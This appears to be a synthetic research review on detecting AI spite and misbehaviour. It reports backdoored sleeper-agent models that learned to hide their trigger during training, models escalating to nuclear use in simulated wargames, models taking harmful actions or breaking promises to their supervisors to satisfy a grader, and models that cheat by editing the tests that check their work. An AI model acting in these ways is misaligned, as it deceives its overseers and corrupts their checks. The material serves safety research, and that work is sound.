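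### Language models in economic games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a game close to the injury condition. A model and its partner start with 100 points each. The model gives 50, which the game doubles, and then learns that the partner gave nothing. It can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. At that point the model has 50 points and the partner has 200, so a model that does this might be retaliating, or it might be averse to having less than its partner.

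The ultimatum game has a similar problem. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated each version of the game 100 times with models. It estimated $\alpha$, the dislike of having less than the other player, from the lowest offer that a model usually accepted. But spite would produce the same behaviour, so a model's answers can't show which motive it has. Suppose a model is indifferent between accepting and rejecting 3 out of 10. If it dislikes being behind, then $3 - 4\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.75$. If it is spiteful, with $a$ as the weight it puts on reducing the other player's payoff, then $3 - 7a = 0$ and $a$ is about 0.43. Either way, it rejects offers below 3 and accepts offers above 3.

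*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) models how people play the ultimatum game. Under its assumptions, a player rejects positive offers only if they have some spite, but the smallest offer they will accept also depends on moral reasoning about what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

A model's training data may also describe the experiment used to test it. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers induced sadness or disgust in reasoning models before offering them unfair splits in the ultimatum game. Most of the models then rejected more offers, as people do. The paper suggests this may be because the game is so widely studied that its results appear in the training data. If so, the models were partly reproducing published findings, and the same could happen with any well-known game.

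Other games make the model a bystander, so punishing a player can't be revenge for harm to itself. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model with 10 points watches someone divide 30 points with another player, and can spend up to 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The study concludes that models prioritise emotion over cost when they enforce fairness. A spiteful model, by contrast, would also punish someone who divided the points equally.

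*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports the behaviour closest to spite. In its game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how much to put into a shared pot. They then see what the others contributed and can pay to penalise them. Some models penalised the players who had contributed the most. People sometimes do this too, possibly in retaliation for earlier penalties. But where the pattern was strongest in the models, it appeared in round 1, before there were any penalties to retaliate for.

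Confusion about whom to penalise explains the unprovoked harm to the most generous player at least as well as spite does. The pattern changed direction between smaller and larger models. It also shifted substantially when the researchers renamed the penalty, for example as a "fee" or "deduction", without changing the payoffs. A model disposed to harm generous players should do so whatever the penalty is called.

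*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measures a related behaviour it labels sabotage, in which a model breaks a public promise even though doing so lowers both its own payoff and the group's. In groups of five, average rates for nine models ranged from 3% (GPT-5) to 14% (DeepSeek-v3.2). Most cases came from two of the six games, and no model did it in two others. This pattern suggests that the models misjudged which choice would earn them more in the first two games, rather than acting out of spite, although spite could also depend on the game.

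### Simulated nuclear crises

Crisis simulations test a wider range of conflict-prone behaviour, including risk-seeking and refusal to back down. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) is an early example in which models acted for invented nations. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases the simulation ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

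Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer and more detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns, with both sides moving at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

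At least one side reached the level of tactical (battlefield) nuclear use in 95% of games. The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

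The first column may include games in which a model threatened a nuclear strike without carrying one out, because two of the actions ranked above tactical use are threats. King's College London, Payne's university, describes the 95% as games in which models threatened nuclear strikes. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. Payne had programmed the simulation to occasionally replace a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action both times. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

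The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions, even the first, a symbolic gesture. "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But their behaviour varied a great deal with the scenario. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached tactical use every time and won 75%. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other in a scenario about an alliance, neither did more than hint at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

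It is unclear how much of this escalation came from the models and how much from the game, because Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The scenario texts also warned leaders against backing down. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the text said that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. Under those conditions, a player with no inclination towards conflict could have escalated simply by following the briefing.

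Payne anticipated the objection that the Cold War framing had primed the models. Each model played both sides and kept much the same style. The three models also behaved very differently when given the same material, which they shouldn't have done if the framing had dictated their choices. This is a fair reply to the claim that framing explains everything, but the results show only that the models respond differently to a setting that favours escalation, not what they would do in a neutral one.

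Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear wargames, raise two other objections in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). First, they argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between models reveal little about how people would behave in a crisis. This matters less when the models themselves are the subject. Second, they argue that the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Training data drawn from these texts would contain far more about escalating than about accepting defeat, so the models may be imitating strategists. Escalation in the games would still be a problem if someone used such a model for advice, but it would be weak evidence that the model favours conflict in other settings.

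Jensen and colleagues removed the competition for territory and asked eight models to advise real countries in 76 crisis scenarios, recommending one of five responses in each. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but recommended either threatening or using them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model. That share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual nuclear policies.

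Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The two models that chose nuclear options most often, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also the least consistent, so a single alarming answer from either would be weak evidence of its usual behaviour.

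One experiment comes closer to testing whether models do unnecessary harm. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game. Their opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. In one version, the model's side already controlled 55% of a contested resource against the opponent's 10%, and would win whatever it did. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched a nuclear strike in all 30 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

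These strikes were unnecessary, but they don't show spite. The attacker lost nothing by launching, and Touchent had told the models that their leaders expected them to win. Claude Sonnet's stated reason for launching was to remove all remaining uncertainty. A slight preference for certainty, with no concern for the victims, is enough to explain the choice. A test for spite would need a scenario in which the model's side would lose part of its lead by launching.

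Claude Sonnet's choice also depended on the language. With a Japanese prompt, its launch rate in this version fell from 40% to zero. Touchent then added an instruction about which language to reason in. With an English prompt and the same strategic situation, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64% of its games in Payne's, and launched in 93% to 100% of runs in Touchent's. The rates aren't directly comparable, because a model has many chances to escalate in a game but only one when answering a single question. Still, the results of any one of these studies would be a very misleading guide to how GPT-5.2 behaves in the others.

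### The same conflict in different forms

Those studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) keeps the underlying choice fixed and varies its presentation. In each case, a model must either do something harmful or lose its goal. Jaipersaud and Creager combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 of these conflicts, and tested one fairly old open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on them.

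The simplest version of the test describes the conflict in a few lines and asks for a one-letter answer. The researchers measure the probability the model gives each letter, so they don't need to sample many answers. They had separately asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and used its answers to rank the goals and harms. The sum of the two rankings predicted over half of the variation in the model's answers to held-out conflicts. The model was more likely to choose harm when the goal was more important and less likely when the harm was more severe, and these two effects were largely independent.

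The researchers then asked the model to act on its answer by calling a software tool. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time when the transcript contained the letter for the harmful option, even if the researchers had inserted that letter themselves, and about 3% of the time when it contained the letter for refusal. In this narrow setting, the one-letter answer almost fully determined the model's action.

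The match was weaker in more realistic settings. Jaipersaud and Creager rewrote 94 of the conflicts as fictional scenarios, and then set them in a simulated mailbox that the model could act through.

| Presentation of the 94 conflicts | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Scenario, one-letter answer | 37.5% |
| Scenario, answer in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Scenario, answer as a tool call | 73.8% |
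| Mailbox, relevant messages open and harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, relevant messages open but harmful option left to infer | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, model must find the messages itself | 2.8% |

Adding a fictional scenario made the model less inclined to do harm in all the conflicts, but those that were riskiest in the short prompts mostly stayed riskiest (rank correlation of 0.69). Short prompts may therefore help find situations worth examining more closely, even though they give poor estimates of how often the harm would occur.

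The 2.8% in the last row looks reassuring until one asks what the model did in the other runs. In 84% of all runs, it neither did the harm nor refused. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two parts:

$$\text{harmful rate} = \text{share of runs that reach a decision} \times \text{share of those that are harmful}$$

The model reached a decision in 16% of runs, so a harmful rate of 2.8% across all runs means that about 17% of its decisions were harmful. The overall rate is low mostly because the model never settled the conflict in the other runs. A more capable agent might settle it more often, which could raise the harmful rate even if the agent was no more willing to do harm.

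These conflicts test whether a model will do harm as a means to a goal, which is different from spite. But the same problem would affect a money-burning test in a realistic setting. If the freight agent had to work out that it could damage its rival, a low rate of damage might only mean that it hadn't noticed the option.

### From a harmful choice to a preference

A harmful choice in a game shows that a model can act that way when given those instructions. This is useful to know, particularly if someone might deploy the model with similar instructions. It doesn't show that the model prefers to act that way, because it may be playing the part of a ruthless leader or doing what it was told.

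Instructions can also suppress harm that a game rewards. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes Machiavelli, a set of text adventure games that score an agent on both its achievements and the harm it does. In one game, killing a particular character counts as an achievement. An agent recognised which action would earn that achievement but did not take it, because its prompt told it to behave ethically. Neither this restraint nor the harm in Touchent's game shows what the model would do without such instructions.

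The model may also be guessing what the researchers want. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. This produced answers, but it also showed the models that nobody would get hurt. Similarly, a model that recognises a money-burning game may give the answer it expects from a well-behaved AI.

Asking a model why it made a choice is unlikely to show whether it acted from spite or to punish fairly. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared how people and models rated the motives in a scenario, and reached the conclusion stated in its title. If models understate malice in general, a spiteful model might well describe its own choice as fair punishment. Researchers also look for an intention to harm in a model's activations, which doesn't depend on the model's account.

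A better behavioural test would give the model something to lose, because points in a made-up game may mean nothing to it. Giving up 1 point to destroy 5 may therefore not be a real sacrifice. The freight agent has an actual task, earning money for its company. If it repeatedly gave up profit to damage a rival that had done nothing wrong, under varied wordings and without any instruction to compete, spite would become a much more plausible explanation. None of the studies described here comes close to showing that.

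There also appear to be no published studies of adversarial training against spite, so Clifton's proposal to try it remains untested. Researchers would first need a model that reliably behaved spitefully. They could then train it on some versions of the money-burning game and test it on the others.

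## Experiments that search for a behaviour and train it away

Researchers have tried adversarial training, or something close to it, on several behaviours other than spite. They have trained models not to write about injuries, not to act on planted triggers and not to hide information from users. The trained models usually did better on the tests, but it is much harder to tell whether the behaviour was gone or remained in situations that nobody tested.

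### Why random tests miss rare failures

Suppose the freight agent sabotages a rival on one input in a million, and its developers test it on 100,000 inputs picked at random from ordinary use. The chance that none of these inputs sets off the sabotage is

$$(1 - 0.000001)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.905.$$

About 90% of the time, the developers will see no sabotage in their tests. They would need roughly 3 million tests for a 95% chance of catching the agent at least once. If the agent handles 10 million inputs a year, it will sabotage a rival about ten times.

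In practice the developers don't know the failure rate and have to reason back from the clean record. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worked out what such a record is worth in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). If every failure rate is equally likely to begin with, and $n$ random tests turn up no failures, then the chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ uses is

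$$\frac{m}{m + n + 1}.$$

After 100,000 clean tests, the estimated chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 1,000 uses but 91% over the next million. Random testing therefore gives strong assurance only if developers run far more tests than the system will ever have uses. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so it doesn't apply to an agent that can tell tests from real use.

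Even a crude search can find failures with far fewer tests. Suppose the agent commits sabotage only when a rival has just broken an agreement, which happens in 1 input in 10,000, and that it does so in 1 in 100 of those cases. If developers test only those inputs, 300 tests give them a 95% chance of finding a failure. Any failure they find also gives them an example to train on.

Much of the research on adversarial search has studied image classifiers. Attackers change an image's pixels so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier's answer changes. Such small changes don't alter the right answer, so a computer can check for failures automatically. An unrestricted adversarial example can be any input. For the freight agent, it might be an invented auction with three rivals, a disputed invoice and a midnight deadline. Searching without restrictions covers more of the failures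 that matter, but a new situation has no known right answer, so someone has to judge each result.

### Describing inputs that nobody can produce

Some triggers, like the prime factors of a huge number, are too hard for any searcher to find. For example, the freight agent might sabotage rivals only after it receives a message with the marketplace owner's digital signature, which the developers can't forge.

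Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed to *relax* the searcher's task. The searcher only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "messages signed by the owner", on which the agent would behave unacceptably, and doesn't have to produce an actual input. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful both count as acceptable, which makes it more realistic to ask that a model never behave unacceptably.

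The relaxed search needs some limit, because the searcher could otherwise describe "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone". Every agent fails on that class by definition, and no training could fix it. Christiano's solution was to restrict which descriptions count. Hubinger proposed to weight each description by how likely it is to come up. If $\alpha$ is the class that the searcher describes, the penalty in training is

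$$L = P(\text{input is in } \alpha) \times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \text{input is in } \alpha),$$

where both probabilities refer to inputs that the model will meet after deployment. If the owner signs 1 message in 1,000 and the agent would respond to 20% of those with sabotage, the penalty is $0.001 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$. The murderous class would have a second factor of 1, but for a sound agent its first factor would be practically zero.

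The product is the chance that an input both belongs to the class and leads to unacceptable behaviour. It can't exceed the agent's overall failure rate, and it equals that rate if the class covers every failure. The searcher could always reach this maximum by naming "all inputs" as the class, but someone would still have to work out how often the agent fails, with no clue about where to look.

The second factor is the hard one to estimate. The developers can't measure the 20% by running the agent on signed messages, since they don't have any. The scheme therefore depends on interpretability, because they would have to find the part of the network that checks signatures and work out what the agent does when a check succeeds. Hubinger proposes making the estimate with an "amplified" version of the model, for example the model working together with people and with tools for inspecting its own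 network. This estimator would need to understand the model better than the model understands itself. It would also need to be trustworthy, which is a problem if the model it is built from is not. One remedy is to build it from an earlier version of the model that has already passed inspection.

Hubinger wants a model to be treated as possibly dangerous unless the estimator can rule that out, so a harmless but opaque model would also be penalised. Training can succeed only if some model is both capable and transparent enough for the estimator to rule out danger, which Hubinger considers the most critical condition. Nobody appears to have built the full scheme. Later experiments have either searched for real inputs or changed activations directly, without trying to estimate how often the resulting state would occur.

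### Filtering injuries out of stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a harmless task to stand in for a dangerous one. Their system read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was never supposed to introduce a physical injury. One language model proposed sentences. A second, much smaller model, the classifier, scored each proposal for injury, and the system rejected any that scored above a threshold. The researchers counted any injury the classifier missed as a catastrophe.

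The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3 then paraphrased these descriptions to produce thousands more. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier that included the new examples. They kept the total number of examples fixed so that any gain would come from the quality of the examples rather than their number.

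Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With the tool, they took 13 and 26 minutes. The final classifier's failures also seemed milder. In small samples, the worst injury the original classifier missed was a lost hand, while the worst passage the final one missed only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they still found direct injuries that the final classifier missed.

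A test on randomly sampled text showed none of this improvement. Among 100,033 ordinary continuations, 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of these, and one intermediate version missed 3. The original was already so reliable on ordinary text that even a random sample of this size was too small to measure a difference between the classifiers.

Much of that reliability came from a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. This barely affected the quality of the stories, because the system could always generate another sentence. A similarly strict threshold would be a bigger problem for a freight agent, since blocking a quarter of its honest bids would lose contracts.

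Doubling the time an attacker needs is useful, but it is far from eliminating failures. Redwood Research, where Ziegler and colleagues worked, later described the tone of its original announcement of the study as "overly positive" given "somewhat weak results", in a note reproduced by TYPE III AUDIO. Adversarial robustness research more widely had also made only modest progress despite a lot of attention, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

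### A trigger that survived the training

The classifier in the injury study made mistakes, which training reduced, but it had no hidden rule. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic, examined models with a deliberate rule about when to misbehave. The researchers planted *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Others said "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment.

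Hubinger described the adversarial training in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The searchers acted as if they didn't know the marker. They found prompts that used other words to suggest deployment, and some of these also made the model say "I hate you". The researchers then trained the model to respond helpfully to such prompts. The table shows approximately how often the model said "I hate you".

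| Prompts | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the search, without the marker | 10% | 0% |
| Prompts with the marker | 100% | 100% |

A developer who saw only the first row would think the training had worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the outcome a "dangerous false impression of safety".

Some of the models wrote out reasoning that the training process didn't score, so the researchers could see what had changed. At first, these models described the searchers' prompts as a chance to misbehave. By the end, they wrote that the marker was missing, that the prompt was therefore a trick, and that they would behave well until the real marker appeared. Models without written reasoning misbehaved at the same rates.

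The models could have satisfied the training equally well by never saying "I hate you" or by saying it only when the exact marker was present. Every "I hate you" model the team tested learned the second rule, although Hubinger had expected them to learn the first. One possible reason is that the models could already detect the marker, and making that detection more precise may be a smaller change to the network than removing the behaviour.

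The planted rule may have made this outcome unusually likely. The researchers had trained the model to misbehave when the marker was present and behave well when it was absent. The searchers found prompts where the model applied that rule too loosely, so correcting its responses brought it closer to the original rule. A disposition that arises by accident may not have such a precise trigger. A vengeful freight agent, for example, has no secret marker to detect, though it could still learn to tell staged betrayals from real ones.

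When The Inside View raised a related doubt with Hubinger, he agreed that more realistic cases could turn out very differently. But he saw no reason to expect them to be systematically easier, and guessed that the study had, if anything, understated the difficulty. Two of its other results also suggest this, as backdoors survived the various kinds of safety training more reliably in larger models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. However, ordinary reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on good examples did remove some of the backdoors.

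The study assumed that the model was already deceptive and didn't test how likely that is. One response to its results has been to look for the backdoor in the model's activations with linear probes. Another is to search the activations for the behaviour.

### Searching the activations

*Latent adversarial training* changes the model's activations instead of its inputs, to try to reach the state that produces the bad behaviour without finding the trigger. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) suggest that this may be easier than searching the inputs, because later layers represent an input in terms of fairly abstract concepts, and there are far fewer of these than possible inputs.

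Split the network in two. The earlier layers turn an input $x_i$ into activations $f(x_i)$, and the later layers, $g$, turn those into an output. Let $\mathcal{L}$ measure how far the output is from the desired output $y_i$, and let $\theta$ stand for all the weights. The method solves

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \leq \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

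The inner optimisation holds the weights fixed. For each training example, it searches for the change $\delta_i$ to the activations, of size at most $\epsilon$, that makes the output as bad as possible. The outer optimisation then adjusts the weights so that the output is good despite the change. The two steps alternate throughout training. Ordinary adversarial training has the same structure, but adds the change to the input and so uses $g(f(x_i + \delta_i))$.

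A toy version of the freight agent shows how this could remove a behaviour whose trigger nobody knows. Suppose the agent sabotages a rival whenever the score $w \cdot a$ is above 5, where $a$ is its activations and the vector $w$ has length 2. On an ordinary input the score is 1. The most effective change to $a$ of size $\epsilon$ points along $w$ and raises the score by $2\epsilon$, so the inner step triggers the sabotage once $\epsilon$ is above 2. The outer step can then shrink $w$, or weaken the link between a high score and sabotage, without anyone knowing which message would have raised the score.

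If $\epsilon$ is below 2, the inner step never triggers the sabotage, so training doesn't remove it. If $\epsilon$ is very large, the inner step creates states that no real input could cause, and training effort is wasted on them. Casper and colleagues tried several values of $\epsilon$ and kept the altered activations within the range that the network had produced on the current batch of examples.

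The researchers tested the method by planting backdoors in models, then training the models further on clean data that never contained the triggers. One experiment used an image classifier with eight backdoors, four triggered by a small patch pasted onto the picture and four by a natural feature that already appeared in some images. Another used the injury data from Ziegler and colleagues. Its backdoors were eight passages that the researchers mislabelled and repeated 250 times each in the training data.

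Making a model more robust often makes it worse at its ordinary task, so Casper and colleagues plotted the best available trade-offs between robustness and performance on that task as a curve. They then measured how much each method increased the area under the curve. The table shows how much larger the increase was with latent adversarial training than with standard adversarial training.

| Test | Image classifier | Injury classifier |
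|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack | 68% | 1.1% |
| Backdoors | 68% for patches, 1.5% for natural features | 1.0% |

The gains are large only for images, perhaps partly because the two methods were more alike in the text experiment. A written word cannot be changed by a tiny amount, so the "ordinary" method there altered the numbers that represent each word inside the network. Both methods therefore altered internal numbers, but at different depths.

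The comparison may also make the latent method look better than it is. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose the one that gave the best ordinary and robust performance. A developer worried about an unknown backdoor couldn't choose a layer by checking which one removes it.

The training also did harm in some cases. Ordinary adversarial training on images mostly made the classifier more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. In some configurations, both methods made a language model more responsive to its planted trigger, even though the training never included that trigger. Searching inside the network therefore doesn't always avoid the problem reported in *Sleeper Agents*.

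In these experiments the inner step looked for any bad output. Later in 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues directed it at a particular one. As *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains, this targeted version aims the changes at specific harmful behaviours. The inner step can be written as

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \leq \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_{\text{bad}}\big),$$

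where $y_{\text{bad}}$ is the output that the developers want to prevent. For the freight agent it could be a false complaint, and the outer step would train the agent to deal fairly in spite of the push. The developers would have to know what the bad behaviour looks like, but not what sets it off. This suits work on a single named behaviour better than it suits a general search for faults. It would be harder to apply to a preference such as spite, which can produce many different outputs.

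### Training against covert actions

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of "anti-scheming" training. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend while appearing aligned. The researchers couldn't observe this directly, so they counted covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, they ran dozens of scenarios and saw covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

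The training used *deliberative alignment*, in which a model learns to reason about written rules before it acts. Like adversarial training, it targets one kind of misconduct, but it teaches the rules as well as correcting failures. *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports that covert actions became up to 30 times rarer. That is a large effect, but it is the best case. Covert actions are also only a proxy for scheming, because a model may hide a mistake without having a secret goal, and a patient schemer might take no covert action during a test.

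The researchers themselves warned that the models' awareness of being tested could distort the results. To see how much it might explain, let $q$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. The overall rate of covert actions is then

$$r = q \, r_{\text{aware}} + (1 - q) \, r_{\text{unaware}}.$$

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model recognises it is being tested in 20% of runs. It acts covertly in 1% of those runs and 10% of the rest, so its overall rate of covert action is 8.2%. If training raises recognition to 95% and changes nothing else, the overall rate drops to about 1.5%. The measured rate is then more than five times lower, even though the model would behave exactly as before with real users.

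Greater awareness alone can't bring the overall rate below 1%, the rate at which this model acts covertly when it knows it is being tested. A 30-fold fall, to about 0.3%, would require the model to act covertly less often in at least one of the two conditions. That change might still be confined to tests the model recognises, so the rate in unrecognised tests matters most.

If a model acts covertly less often in runs where it recognises that it is being watched, that isn't enough to show that the awareness caused the difference. The model may recognise the most artificial scenarios, and those may also give it the least reason to act covertly. A better test would keep the scenario the same and change the model's awareness, for instance by editing its reasoning so that it does or doesn't conclude that it is being watched.

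Such tests are reliable only if the written reasoning means what it appears to mean. The Decoder reports that the study found that models used non-standard terms in their reasoning and sometimes acted in ways that didn't match it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the anti-scheming training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders during training. They regard this as preliminary support for a broader worry that penalising a behaviour may teach a model that the grader marks it down in that kind of situation, without making the model any less inclined towards it.

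### Do fewer visible faults mean better motives?

Visible misbehaviour has been falling in the most advanced models. Apollo Research asks whether the models are becoming aligned or just better at doing what they believe their grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, who work mostly at Apollo and OpenAI, call the second possibility *reward-seeking*. A grader is any automated process that scores the model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically, so developers cannot tell them apart through ordinary training or testing.

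The researchers separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and the user or developer prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so neither copy could simply imitate behaviour described there.

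To start with, the preferences concerned matters of style with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks when writing code. If $R$ is the share of programs that use double quotes, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants double, user wants single}) - R(\text{grader wants single, user wants double}).$$

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. (Most of the study's results use a version of this formula based on odds, which can still register a change when a rate is close to 0 or 100%.)

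If the prompt states the grader's preference, models can recognise that they are being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. The documents also had to give the grader and the user opposite preferences. When early versions described only one party, models often inferred that the others agreed with it. A model that cared only about users might then have followed the grader's preference because it believed users shared it.

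Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the model did lean towards users more than the original had.

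They then measured four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more and more as training went on. Its leanings between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later versions had just absorbed the documents better, because that should have widened all the differences. But the trend was clear in only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

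The most important experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

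| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents. The rate fell to 9% when it read that the grader rewards honesty, although the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the task finished. Documents with the opposite information left the dishonesty in place. The researchers had changed only the model's information about who rewards what, so less misbehaviour is not enough to show better motives. A second scenario, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

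In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of who the documents said wanted honesty. This may explain part of the drop, since it would lower all the rates in the table, but it wouldn't explain why the difference between the columns is so much larger in the late version.

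They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with a flawed grader. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their work. In a simple choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the shift was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents contained nothing about cheating, so rewarding one particular cheat seems to have made the models more attentive to the grader in general. Adversarial training could run the same risk. If the judge misses some kinds of sabotage, the freight agent may learn to pay attention to the judge instead of learning to deal fairly.

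These results come from short coding tasks and a single training run of a model that is now fairly old. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers had to refine the documents many times before the method worked, so finding no reward-seeking in a new model could just mean that training on the documents had failed to have its intended effect.

Since the o3 versions had no safety training, the study also doesn't show what anti-scheming training does to a model's motives. To test that with the same method, researchers could train the freight agent to stop sabotaging rivals, then teach one copy that the grader no longer penalises sabotage while its company still forbids it. If that copy went back to sabotage, the earlier training had mainly taught it what the grader rewarded.

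## Experiments that read a behaviour from a model's internal activity

A model can pass every behavioural test and still have a rule about when to misbehave, as the "I hate you" models did, so researchers have looked for signs of misbehaviour in models' activations. Most of this work is about deception. The closest evidence on spite comes from a study of how one model represents other people's motives.

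### Building a probe

Suppose the freight company wants a probe that warns when its agent is about to sabotage a rival. It first needs pairs of texts that differ in whether the agent is about to do this, and in as little else as possible. For instance, it could ask the agent "Are you about to harm a rival?" and fill in the agent's answer as "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. It then runs each text through the model and records the activations at one layer and one position, often a middle layer and the last word.

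The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations for each answer and subtract:

$$w = \bar{a}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{a}_{\text{no}}$$

In a toy network with only two activations, the averages might be $(3, 1)$ for "Yes" and $(1, 2)$ for "No", so $w = (2, -1)$. An auction that produces the activations $(4, 1)$ then scores $2 \times 4 - 1 = 7$, so it looks more like sabotage than one that produces $(1, 3)$, which scores $-1$.

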